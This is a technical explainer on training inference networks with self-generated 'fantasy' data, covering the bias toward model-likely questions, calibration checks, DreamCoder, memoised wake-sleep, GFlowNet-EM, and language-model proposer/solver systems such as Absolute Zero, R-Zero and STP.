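Suppose the model gives a question a probability of one in a million, so it appears about 10 times in 10 million fantasies. Suppose also that the network's forward KL on this question is 5 nats. If the question has only one correct answer, the network gives that answer a probability of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. Yet this error adds only $5 \times 0.000001 = 0.000005$ to the average sleep loss. In the illness example, a loss measured on 10 million fantasies has a random error of about 0.0002, over 30 times as large, so you couldn't tell from the measured loss whether the network had learned to answer the rare question.

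If the same question makes up 1% of real questions, the error adds 0.05 nats to the average over real questions, which is 10,000 times as much. To get a general formula, write $D(x)$ for the forward KL between the posterior and the network's answer at $x$. Provided the model can generate every real question,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}(x)}[D(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\, D(x)\right] \le \left(\max_x \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right) \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}[D(x)].$$

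The last factor is the sleep loss minus the loss that even a perfect network would have because some answers are uncertain. The average error on real questions is therefore at most this difference times the largest ratio of real frequency to model frequency. The error equals this bound when all of it falls on the question with the largest ratio, as it does if the network gets only the one-in-a-million question wrong.

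In the illness model, tests are positive 70% of the time in reality and 26% of the time in fantasies, so the largest ratio is about 2.7 and a small sleep loss guarantees good answers for real patients. Larger problems have much larger ratios because the mismatches in individual features multiply. If an observation has 50 independent features and the ratio for each is at most 1.2, the ratio for the whole observation can reach about 9,100. The bound fails if real questions occur where $p_\theta(x)$ is zero, because those questions never appear in fantasies and the sleep loss puts no limit on the network's answers to them. Bayes' rule doesn't define a correct answer to them either, so the model has to change first.

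This data-distribution bias also affects fixed simulators. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, note that a flexible enough network with unlimited simulated data would learn the exact posterior, but that with finite data its answers outside the simulated range can be arbitrarily bad. They trained a network on 1,024 simulated pairs from a simple model in which ten hidden numbers each have a standard bell-curve prior, and each observation is the hidden number plus noise of variance 1. For any observation, the correct posterior has a mean of half the observed value and a variance of 0.5. When the observations were close to 2 in all ten coordinates, the network was overconfident, giving a variance of almost zero. The training data could have included such observations, since about 3% of the model's own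 observations lie at least that far from the centre, although very few lie in that particular direction.

### Why checks on fantasies miss the problem

The usual check of an inference method, *simulation-based calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018), also uses the model's own samples. One draws a cause from the prior, generates an observation from it, and uses the method to draw, say, 99 samples from the posterior. One then counts how many are smaller than the true cause. If the method is exact, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so a histogram of the counts over many repetitions should be flat. A hump in the middle indicates that the method's posteriors are too wide on average, and a dip indicates that they are too narrow.

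The check relies on the fact that exact posteriors, averaged over the model's observations, equal the prior. In the illness example, 26% of fantasies get the answer 0.69 and 74% get 0.03, which averages to 0.20, the prior rate of illness. The average weights each observation by $p_\theta(x)$, just as the sleep loss does. With 1,000 repetitions, the one-in-a-million question has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, and even then it would add a single count to the histogram. A test set of held-out fantasies has the same weakness.

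More repetitions don't reveal every error. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) note that errors in opposite directions in two regions can cancel and leave the histogram flat. They also report that a check based only on the hidden causes can't detect a method that ignores the observation. A network that answers 0.20 for every patient would pass such a check. Also checking the likelihood, $p_\theta(x \mid z)$, exposes this error.

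Talts and colleagues openly state that the method offers no guarantee for any single observation, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) likewise says that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only when averaged over the prior. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a flat histogram as evidence about real questions.

### Checks that start from real observations

Säilynoja and colleagues restrict the check to the region around a real observation. They draw causes from the posterior the method infers for that observation, generate new data from each cause, and then infer the posterior given the real and new data together. If the inference is exact, the original draws and the new posterior samples again have the same distribution.

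They tried this on networks that infer features of human decision-making from response times and brain recordings. The networks for two candidate models both passed ordinary simulation-based calibration and recovered known causes from simulated data. But when the check started from two real datasets, one network showed minor errors on one dataset, and the other network was badly miscalibrated on both for one quantity, the average time the brain takes to encode what the eyes see.

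Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the answer, because the new data still come from the model and the starting causes come from the method under test. A network that always outputs 0.20 would also pass, unless the check includes the likelihood.

A test that needs less computation checks whether a real observation looks like the simulated ones. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) compute a short summary of each dataset and measure its distance from the average of the simulated summaries, adjusted for their spread. They flag any real dataset that lies further out than 95% of the simulated ones. If the summary were the ten coordinates, this rule would flag the observations near 2 on which Mishra and colleagues' network failed. However, Li and colleagues warn that a small distance doesn't imply that the network's answer is good.

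For flagged datasets, they weight the network's guesses by $p_\theta(x, z)/q_\phi(z \mid x)$, as in a wake update, and examine the largest weights. If a few guesses dominate, the network's answer was poor and the weighted answer is unreliable too. This check needs no known answers, but it can miss a cause that never appears among the guesses. In the cluster experiment, if a network always assigned the value 150 to cluster 9, its guesses would all have equal weight and it would appear perfect. Guesses from another source, such as uniformly chosen clusters, would reveal the error.

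Testing on real questions with known answers, such as patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed by an operation, avoids these blind spots. But this tests the network and the model together, so it's unclear which of them caused a wrong answer. Such cases are also scarce, which is the main reason to train on fantasies.

### Starting fantasies from real data

One way to reduce the bias is to generate fantasies that resemble real observations. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, did this with a "contrastive" form of wake-sleep. Their generative model has two-way connections between its top two layers and downward connections below them. Each fantasy takes three steps:

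1. The inference network takes a real image and samples hidden states up to the top of the model.
2. The top two layers update each other a few times, which moves their states towards ones that the model would generate by itself.
3. The downward connections produce a new image from those states.

The network then learns to recover the hidden states that produced the new image, as in an ordinary sleep phase. If step 2 uses only a few updates, the new images stay close to the data, but with very many updates the method becomes plain sleep sampling.

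The answers are no longer exact samples from the model's posterior, because the top states don't follow the model's prior. Suppose 70% of real patients test positive and the network's output matches the current illness model's posterior. The network then samples "ill" for about 49% of patients. If fantasies start from those samples, without step 2, 49% of the fantasy patients are ill. The network therefore learns to give a 0.90 probability of illness after a positive test, although the current model's posterior is 0.69. The discrepancy is harmless here because 0.90 is also the correct answer after the model's next exact update. In general, whether it is harmless depends on how good the network's estimates are.

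In contrastive training, the network's guesses also determine where fantasies start. Hinton, Osindero and Teh acknowledge that if the network always picks one explanation and ignores other equally good ones, contrastive training won't recover them, whereas fantasies drawn entirely from the model would. Contrastive training reduces the bias towards common and unsurprising questions, but introduces some bias towards questions the network has already solved.

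They trained their model of handwritten digits one layer at a time, then adjusted all the layers together with this method. The error rate on test images fell from 2.49% to 1.39%, and to 1.25% after further training with more images. The whole procedure works well, but these results don't isolate the benefit of starting from real data, because the adjustment also changed the generative weights. Errors on a separate validation set fell noticeably each time the researchers increased the number of updates in step 2, from 3 to 6 to 10. So staying as close as possible to the data wasn't best, although the extra updates may have helped the model's top layers more than the inference network.

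### Learning from real questions without answers

*Self-consistency losses* train the network directly on real observations without sampling from the posterior. They use the identity $p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x, z)/p_\theta(z \mid x)$. The right side must be the same for every cause $z$, because the left side doesn't depend on $z$. Replacing the posterior with the network's answer $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ turns the right side into the raw weight of the wake update, and if this weight varies between causes, the network's answer is wrong. The loss is the variance of the logarithm of this weight over sampled causes. For a positive test, the loss is about 0.58 if the network gives illness a probability of 0.3. It is zero at the correct probability, 0.69, because the weights are then equal.

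Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (*Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, 2023) introduced the loss to make better use of a small number of simulations. They applied it to simulated observations, so the loss was still averaged over questions generated by the model. They sampled the causes from the network itself. Because this works badly early in training, they recommend starting the loss's weight at zero and increasing it gradually.

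Mishra and colleagues applied the loss to observations from outside the simulations, alongside the usual training on simulated pairs. They prove that both losses have the same minimum, the exact posterior, wherever the unlabelled observations come from, provided the likelihood is known and the causes cover the posterior. In the ten-dimensional example, 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 were enough for nearly perfect answers even for observations further out, and as few as four gave clear improvements. The unlabelled observations had to come from a different region than the simulated ones. With 100 hidden numbers, the loss still helped considerably, but the answers were less accurate.

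The researchers also tested the loss on air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. A network trained only on simulations was very inaccurate for many countries. After they added the loss on real data from eight of the countries, the network's answers agreed closely with a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run for all but one of the 15. In a model of a neuron's electrical activity, the loss reduced prediction error for almost all of 1,000 test datasets outside the simulated range. The unlabelled data in the neuron test were simulations from a broader prior, so the air traffic result is better evidence about real questions.

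The method requires a formula for the likelihood. When Mishra and colleagues estimated it with a second network, the benefits persisted but the errors were larger. The identity alone can't train both networks, because a wrong answer can be consistent with a wrong likelihood. For example, an inference network that always returns the prior is consistent with a model in which every cause makes the observation equally likely. In wake-sleep training the generative model provides the likelihood, so this loss should probably adjust only $\phi$ and leave $\theta$ to the wake phase. The correct answer would still change as the generative model learned.

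Like the importance-weight check, the loss can miss causes that the network never guesses, since both groups sampled causes from the network. For example, the network that always answers "cluster 9" for the value 150 has a variance of zero. The target is the model's posterior, so the loss also can't correct errors that come from the model itself.

### When the bias is acceptable

A network with limited capacity can't answer every question well, so it may be sensible to give up accuracy on rare ones. Suppose it can either reduce its error by 0.01 nats on a question that makes up half of all cases, or remove a 5-nat error on a question that comes up once in a million. The first change lowers the average error by 0.005 nats and the second by 0.000005. The second is better only if each nat of error on the rare question matters more than a thousand times as much.

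This argument supports favouring questions that are common in reality. Bornschein and Bengio describe contrastive wake-sleep as putting the network's capacity "where it matters most", close to the training data. Plain fantasies do the same only if the model's frequencies roughly match reality. Otherwise they can use capacity on questions that nobody will ask. Säilynoja and colleagues give an example with a model of hare and lynx populations, though they used Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of a network. Ordinary simulation-based calibration indicated errors, partly because the prior allowed unrealistic combinations of birth and death rates. The check based on fur-trade records from 1900 to 1920 indicated none.

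The argument also assumes that mistakes on rare questions do about as much harm as mistakes on common ones. Missing a rare but treatable disease may do far more. As a compromise, Li and colleagues' workflow uses the network for ordinary datasets and Markov chain Monte Carlo for those that fail both the distance test and the weight check. The Markov chains start from the network's guesses to save time. The network can then specialise in common questions, as long as the tests detect the rare ones it gets wrong.

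## How do program-learning and other structured systems train on their own fantasies?

In a program-learning system, the hidden cause is a computer program. The question $x$ is a task, such as a few lists before and after some change, and the answer $z$ is a program that makes the change. Fantasies are easy to produce, because running a random program creates a task that the program solves. Finding a program for a given task is much harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns to find these programs while extending its own programming language.

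### One cycle of DreamCoder

DreamCoder's generative model is a library of functions, each with a weight. It builds a program by choosing functions at random according to their weights, so short programs tend to be more probable. Training starts with a small library and typically 100 to 200 real tasks, then repeats three phases:

1. **Wake.** For a batch of real tasks, DreamCoder tries programs in decreasing order of the probability that the inference network gives them. It runs each program to check whether it solves the task, and keeps up to five solutions per task, choosing those with the highest posterior probability.
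2. **Abstraction.** DreamCoder rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms and looks for code that they share. It adds a shared piece to the library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. **Dreaming.** The inference network trains on an equal mix of fantasies and *replays*, which are real tasks paired with the solutions found for them.

For example, one solution might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number. Written with only basic functions, each has its own loop, and they share little visible code. After rewriting, they share a loop that applies a function to every element, which programmers call "map". In this example, each solution has about $10^{14}$ possible rewritings, and DreamCoder represents them all in a graph with a million nodes.

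The wake and abstraction phases together fit the generative model to real data, as the 1995 wake phase did. They have two safeguards that the earlier cluster experiment lacked. First, the network only sets the order of the search, so the search can still reach low-probability programs before time runs out. Second, when a task consists of inputs and outputs, running a proposed program shows whether it is wrong, so wrong programs don't affect the library.

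Replays train the network on real tasks, but only on those the search has already solved. In a revised version of *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) say that the training tasks should range from easy to hard and share useful functions. Easy problems about lists wouldn't help with hard problems about graphs.

### From a random program to a training pair

Suppose DreamCoder's library has 20 pieces, including "map", addition, 0 and 1. DreamCoder uses the library to generate a program that adds one to every number in a list and then adds zero. It takes the program's inputs from real tasks. Given [7 2 3] and [4 3], the program returns [8 3 4] and [5 4], and these two input-output pairs form the question.

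The classic sleep phase would use the generated program as the answer, including its pointless zero. DreamCoder instead uses the most probable program that solves the task, which here just adds one to every number. In symbols, DreamCoder maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}\big[\log q_\phi(z^*(x) \mid x)\big], \qquad z^*(x) = \arg\max_z\, p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

Finding $z^*$ separately for every fantasy would take a lot of search. The 2021 version avoids this by listing programs from most to least probable instead of sampling them. If programs can only succeed or fail at a task, the first one on the list that solves it is also the best. But programs too improbable to make the list never produce fantasies, whereas random sampling would occasionally reach them. This probably strengthens the bias toward likely questions.

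### Why train on the best program?

In the illness example, training on the most probable cause would have pushed the network's answer from 0.69 to 1. DreamCoder can tolerate this distortion because it uses the network's probabilities to order a search rather than as final answers.

The posterior is a poor guide for this search because it spreads probability over many versions of the same program. For example, there are 4,862 ways to bracket a sum of ten ones. Suppose the network gives this sum a total probability of 10%. If it spreads that evenly over all the versions, each gets about 0.002%, and up to 44,000 wrong programs could come first in the search. If it puts the whole 10% on one version, at most nine wrong programs could come first. Favoring one version of each program also means the search wastes less time on different versions of the same wrong program.

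Ellis and colleagues compared two training targets, the posterior and the best program, on programs that add zeros and ones. They drew 500 programs from each trained network. When the target was the posterior, 56% of the programs grouped additions to the right and 32% added a zero. When it was the best program, 98% grouped additions to the right and 2.5% added a zero. The network also needed to be given the function whose argument it was filling in. Without that context, it avoided adding zero only by never using zero.

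The best-program target is a bigger drawback when several programs fit the evidence. For example, five strings of text may fit both a strict pattern and a loose one, but the target trains the network to propose only the more probable pattern. Keeping five solutions per task preserves some alternatives for the library, but the network isn't trained to propose them.

### How a growing library changes the fantasies

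Suppose that all 20 pieces in the library are equally likely at every choice, and ignore the choice of variables. A program that finds the largest number in a list of positive numbers might use four pieces: a loop that carries a running result, a comparison, an if-statement and 0. A program that also adds one to the result needs two more pieces, so the library generates it with probability $1/20^6$, or one in 64 million.

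If solutions to real tasks lead DreamCoder to add "largest" as a function, a program with the same behaviour needs only three pieces, each chosen from 21. Its probability rises nearly 7,000-fold, to about one in 9,300. The program that adds one to every number still needs three pieces, so its probability falls slightly, from one in 8,000 to one in 9,300. Likely questions still appear more often in fantasies, but which questions are likely now depends on what the real tasks had in common.

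Ellis and colleagues report a much larger change for sorting a list. With the functions learned after six cycles, DreamCoder found a solution with five function calls, while the same program takes 32 calls in the starting language. In drawing tasks, early fantasies were mostly single line segments, while later ones combined learned shapes in ways that no training task did. The published pictures are the most interesting from five runs, so they don't show what a typical fantasy looks like.

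The correct answers also change with the library. Once the library contains "largest", the best program for finding the largest number and adding one has three pieces instead of six. DreamCoder therefore trains the network until it converges after each change to the library, which resembles the variant of wake-sleep that "sleeps well". This keeps the network from falling far behind the library, but the network has to relearn many answers in every cycle.

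### Does dreaming help?

Ellis and colleagues compared the full system with reduced versions in six domains: list processing, text editing, drawing with a simulated pen, building block towers, describing patterns in text, and fitting curves. One version had no inference network and another couldn't add functions to its library. In drawing and tower building, neither solved more than 60% of new tasks, while the full system solved nearly all of them. The network also led to deeper libraries, with more layers of functions built on other functions. At the same library depth, versions with a network solved more tasks than versions without one.

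The network helped the system infer more specific text patterns. Given five American phone numbers, the full system inferred a pattern of three digits in brackets, then three digits, a hyphen and four digits. Without the network, it inferred a looser pattern that generated strings such as "z40192) 51(8".

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% after. With the competition's limits of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best entrant. DreamCoder used one learned library for all the problems instead of the hand-made library that the competition supplied for each.

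These results support having an inference network, but they don't isolate the benefit of fantasies, because removing the dreaming phase removes the whole network and the replays along with it. The main argument for fantasies is that 100 to 200 tasks are too few to train a large network, which is plausible, but these results don't test it.

Evidence for the best-program target is also indirect. DreamCoder solved an average of 84.3% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities over five runs. EC2, an earlier system that trains its network on the posterior, averaged 81.1% over three runs. Ellis and colleagues attribute the small advantage to the new target, but EC2 also builds its library differently.

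In one experiment, DreamCoder learned without fantasies. The researchers left out the network because they expected it to be of little use with so few problems. Starting from a few functions that existed in 1959, DreamCoder solved 20 basic programming tasks and rediscovered standard tools such as "map" in about five days on 64 processors.

### Remembering good explanations

Reweighted wake-sleep discards its guesses after each step, so it has to repeat the same hard search when an observation comes up again. *Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep* (Hewitt, Le and Tenenbaum, 2020) introduces an algorithm that instead keeps a small memory of explanations for each real observation. At each visit, the inference network proposes new explanations, the current generative model scores them alongside the stored ones, and the memory keeps the best. One explanation, drawn in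 proportion to its score $p_\theta(x,z)$, then trains the generative model. In the standard version, the same explanation is also replayed to train the inference network. A variant trains the inference network on fantasies instead.

The memory acts as an approximate posterior. If $S$ is the set of stored explanations and each has a probability proportional to its score, the likelihood bound becomes

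$$L(x) = \log \sum_{z \in S} p_\theta(x, z),$$

and its gap from the log-likelihood is $-\log c$, where $c$ is the share of the posterior that $S$ covers. In the earlier example of astronomers, stars and telescopes, a memory holding both parses has no gap. One holding only the 57% parse has a gap of 0.56 nats.

Finding a better explanation raises this bound, and a small update to the generative model also raises it on average. The two steps therefore share an objective, which the original algorithm lacks. Hewitt and colleagues argue that alternating these steps converges to a local optimum, as long as the network never assigns the best explanations a probability too close to zero.

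The memory makes drift less harmful because the current model rescores old explanations at every visit, whereas the answers in old fantasies go out of date. The memory also keeps explanations available to the generative model after the network forgets them. This gives some protection against branch-pruning, although the network still has to find each explanation once. Replays use only real questions, so they avoid the pull toward the model's likely questions.

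Hewitt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,500 sets of strings from spreadsheets, such as dates or product codes, where the hidden cause was a text pattern. In another test, a hidden rule set each pixel of an image from five neighbouring pixels in the previous column, and 2% of the pixels were then flipped at random. There were over four billion possible rules, and the model also had to estimate the flip rate. A wrong rule makes the image look noisier than it is. Lower values are better throughout the table. $K$ is the number of explanations the generative model scores per step, and for memoised wake-sleep, half come from the memory.

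| Method | Strings, $K=2$ | Strings, $K=10$ | Flip-rate error, $K=2$ | Flip-rate error, $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, wake update | 87.1 | 85.0 | 10.27 | 2.43 |
| Reweighted, sleep update | 88.9 | 85.5 | 23.07 | 15.53 |
| VIMCO | 97.5 | 83.5 | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| Memoised, replays | 84.1 | 82.5 | 1.24 | 0.75 |
| Memoised, fantasies | 82.5 | 82.8 | 5.98 | 4.24 |

On the strings, the memory helped at both values of $K$, and training the network on replays or fantasies made little difference. On the images, replays were clearly better, perhaps because they kept the training on the few rules that produced the real images, while fantasies spread it over billions. Even when the network trained on fantasies, adding a memory cut the error by about three quarters.

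The advantage depends on a few explanations covering most of the posterior. In a clustering test at $K=2$, the memory reduced the divergence from the posterior by about 10 nats when the clusters were well separated, but by only 0.07 nats when they overlapped heavily. Storage also grows with the number of observations. The memory holds no explanations for a new question, so answering one still depends on the network, which in the replay version has trained only on the real observations.

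### Predicting the gradient instead of the posterior

Wenliang and colleagues (2020), in *Amortised Learning by Wake-Sleep*, use fantasies to predict how the generative model should change. The method relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x, z)\big].$$

The left side is the gradient needed for training, and the right side is the posterior average of a simpler gradient. The simpler gradient is easy to compute for a fantasy because $z$ is known. A network trained by least squares to predict the simpler gradient from $x$ learns its average for each $x$, which equals the left side.

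In the illness model, the slope for the bias that sets the rate of illness is $z - 0.2$, so it is 0.8 for an ill patient and −0.2 for a healthy one. The slope averages 0.49 over fantasies with a positive test and −0.17 over those with a negative test. If 70% of real patients test positive, the average over real patients is about 0.29, so the model's rate of illness rises, as it would with exact posteriors.

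The network only has to output the right average slope, so it doesn't need to represent the posterior, which was the problem in the jumping house example. Training still favors likely questions, because the network trains on the model's own questions and has to extrapolate to unusual real ones. Drift also remains, since every update to the model changes the slopes. Hidden causes can't be inferred from the predicted slopes, so that still requires a separate inference network.

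### Sampling in proportion to a reward

The inference network in *GFlowNet-EM for learning compositional latent variable models*, which builds a hidden cause piece by piece, is a *GFlowNet*. It learns to produce each cause with a probability proportional to a score, called its reward. Here the reward is $p_\theta(x,z)$, so a perfectly trained network samples from the posterior. For a cause built in one step, the loss is

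$$\left[\log \frac{Z(x)\, q_\phi(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(x, z)}\right]^2,$$

where $Z(x)$ is a learned estimate of $p_\theta(x)$. For a positive test in the illness example, the loss is zero for both causes when $Z = 0.26$ and the network gives illness a probability of 0.69. The causes used in training can come from any source, so a trainer can mix in random guesses without reweighting them.

GFlowNet-EM adds a sleep phase to this training. In its main experiment, the generative model is a grammar. The grammar samples a parse tree and a sentence, and the network learns to rebuild the tree from the sentence. Joining the words in different orders can produce the same tree, so a second network selects one order by taking the tree apart, and the first network learns to reproduce that order.

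The researchers trained on English sentences of up to 20 words. They first tested the network with a fixed, previously learned grammar, then trained the grammar and network together. The first column of figures measures how well the network infers trees, and the second measures how well the learned grammar predicts new sentences. Both are in nats per word, and lower is better.

| Training of the network | Fixed grammar | Grammar still learning |
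|---|---|---|
| Reward loss and sleep phase | 5.97 | 5.70 |
| Reward loss only | 8.56 | 5.91 |
| Sleep phase only | 6.03 | 6.08 |
| Exact posterior | 5.65 | 5.74 |

The sleep phase produced almost all of the gain when the grammar was fixed. When the grammar was changing, the sleep phase alone did worse than the reward loss alone, though adding it to the reward loss still helped. *GFlowNet-EM* suggests drift as the reason, because the network may need to explore to keep up with a changing reward. But an untrained grammar also produces sentences unlike English, so data-distribution bias could have the same effect. A third possible reason is that the full method improved its guesses with a short Markov chain. Removing only that step worsened the result from 5.70 to 6.02, almost as bad as the sleep phase alone.

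The reward loss trains the network on real sentences, which counters the pull toward likely questions. The clearest evidence about drift comes from the loss threshold that delays updates to the grammar. Without it, the grammar tended to collapse until most of its symbols had almost no probability, much like branch-pruning. Four different schedules that used the threshold all ended between 5.76 and 5.79 nats per word.

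## What changes when a language model writes its own training questions?

A wake-sleep fantasy always comes with an answer that is correct for the model, but a question written by a language model usually doesn't come with a reliable answer. A language model can write a hard maths problem without having solved it. If it also writes an answer, that answer is just another attempt at the problem and may be wrong, so the trainer has to get the answer some other way.

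Since 2025, researchers have built many systems in which a *proposer* writes questions and a *solver* answers them. Most train both roles by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver answers, so the questions change as the solver improves.

### Where the answers come from

Some systems use a checker, such as a Python interpreter to compute what a program returns or a proof assistant like Lean to check whether a proof is valid. Lean doesn't supply the proof, however, so the solver has no answer to learn from when it never proves a conjecture.

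Without a checker, a system can sample several answers from the solver and treat the most common one as correct. This works for any question with a short final answer, but if the solver tends to make the same mistake, the system will accept that mistake as the correct answer.

The method closest to a sleep phase is to write the answer first and derive the question from it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with short programs. Suppose the proposer writes a program that squares a number, along with the input 3. Python runs it and returns 9. Hiding one part of this example gives a question:

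- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 9, find an input.
- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

In abduction and induction, the hidden part is a cause that produced the visible part, as in a fantasy, but the grading is different because the solver doesn't have to recover the original cause. Python accepts any input that returns 9, so −3 is as good as 3, and any program that reproduces all the outputs, including some the solver wasn't shown.

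### Absolute Zero step by step

In Absolute Zero, one language model plays both roles. Its only starting example is a program that returns its input unchanged. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier examples and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it fails, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
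3. The model attempts the resulting question several times, and Python grades each attempt.
4. A correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of attempts that succeed.
5. Both sets of rewards update the model. The system compares each reward with the average for the same role and question type, so an easy type of question doesn't look like good performance.

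The proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It equals 0.9 at a solve rate of 0.1, 0.5 at 0.5, and 0.1 at 0.9. It is therefore highest for the hardest questions that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The description is more accurate when we account for the limited number of attempts. If the true solve rate is $s$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, it fails them all with probability $(1-s)^n$, and the average reward is $(1-s) - (1-s)^n$. With eight attempts, the average reward is 0.47 at a solve rate of 0.1, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.9. It peaks at 0.65, when the solve rate is about 0.26. More attempts would move the peak towards harder questions.

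### R-Zero step by step

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to maths problems in ordinary language, which an interpreter can't check. It starts with two copies of the same model and trains one as the proposer, which it calls the Challenger, and the other as the solver. A round has three stages:

1. **Train the proposer.** The proposer writes questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The reward depends on $\hat p$, the share of answers that match the most common one. The system subtracts a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the batch.
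2. **Build a training set.** The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question if between three and seven answers match the most common one, which becomes its label.
3. **Train the solver.** The solver earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

The prompt also tells the proposer to write a final answer, but the labels come from the vote. Before the penalty, the proposer's reward is

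$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

which equals 0.2 at 0.1, 1.0 at 0.5 and 0.2 at 0.9.

Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half by noting that the variance of the solver's reward, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, is largest there. Their training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. If every answer earns the same reward, the solver learns nothing from the question.

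$\hat p$ measures agreement among the solver's answers, but this justification assumes it is the solver's success rate. If the solver gives the right answer once and the same wrong answer nine times, the solve rate is 0.1 and $\hat p$ is 0.9. If the ten answers include five identical wrong ones, three right ones and two other wrong ones, the proposer earns the full reward of 1. The question then passes the filter, and the solver trains on the wrong answer.

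### A proof checker instead of a vote

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trains a language model to write formal proofs. The proposer sees a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The solver makes 32 attempts to prove it, and Lean checks each one. Correct proofs train the solver. A conjecture trains the proposer only if between one and eight attempts succeed, a successful proof uses the lemma, and the conjecture passes a filter for elegance.

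The three systems therefore treat the same solve rates quite differently:

| Solver's success rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R-Zero (agreement with the vote) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| STP | kept | dropped | dropped |

STP provides good evidence that questions of suitable difficulty help. The usual alternative, expert iteration, has the solver attempt a fixed list of theorems and trains it on any proofs it finds. At one point in training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the theorems it had not yet proved succeeded, so the solver had almost nothing to learn from. In contrast, the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's conjectures.

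After 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems translated into Lean by machine, compared with about 13% for the previous best, by expert iteration. Many of the remaining statements are false or lack an assumption. Dong and Ma examined 20 of them by hand and judged 13 unprovable, which puts the highest possible score between 39% and 69%. On miniF2F, a set of high-school problems, STP proved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

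### How much do models improve?

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on three coding and six maths benchmarks. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. It also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written maths problems.

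Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on four other base models and compared it with R-Zero. They also trained a solver on questions from an untrained proposer. The table gives averages over seven maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Untrained proposer | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
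| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Absolute Zero helped both Qwen models but barely improved the OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama. These results come from a partial replication by a competing group, and they suggest that the original experiments' large gains don't carry over to every model. R-Zero scored highest on maths throughout, which is less surprising because it trained on maths, while Absolute Zero trained on code. On general reasoning questions, Absolute Zero scored higher than R-Zero with OctoThinker-3B, 16.0 to 11.1.

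Training on questions from an untrained proposer produces a quarter to two thirds of R-Zero's gain. Rewarding the proposer for writing difficult questions added 4.9 points for Qwen3-4B but only 1.5 to 1.8 for the other three models. Much of the benefit therefore comes from practising on self-written questions of any kind.

### What happens over successive rounds

Huang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B for four rounds and used Gemini, a stronger model, to judge the voted answers. They also tried a version in which a single model plays both roles. (Their averages for the same model differ slightly between experiments.)

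| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models: maths average | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Two models: voted answers correct | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| One model: maths average | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| One model: voted answers correct | 63% | 47% | 33% | 34% |

By the third round, about half the labels were wrong. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over the same three rounds. The two judges' estimates differ by up to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but it declined steeply by both measures.

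Wrong labels don't fully explain why scores eventually fall. A smaller 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse, since the system trains entirely on its own output. They also suggest that using a single model as both proposer and solver does worse because the two roles then share the same biases. Absolute Zero also uses a single model for both roles, but it gets its reference answers by running Python code.

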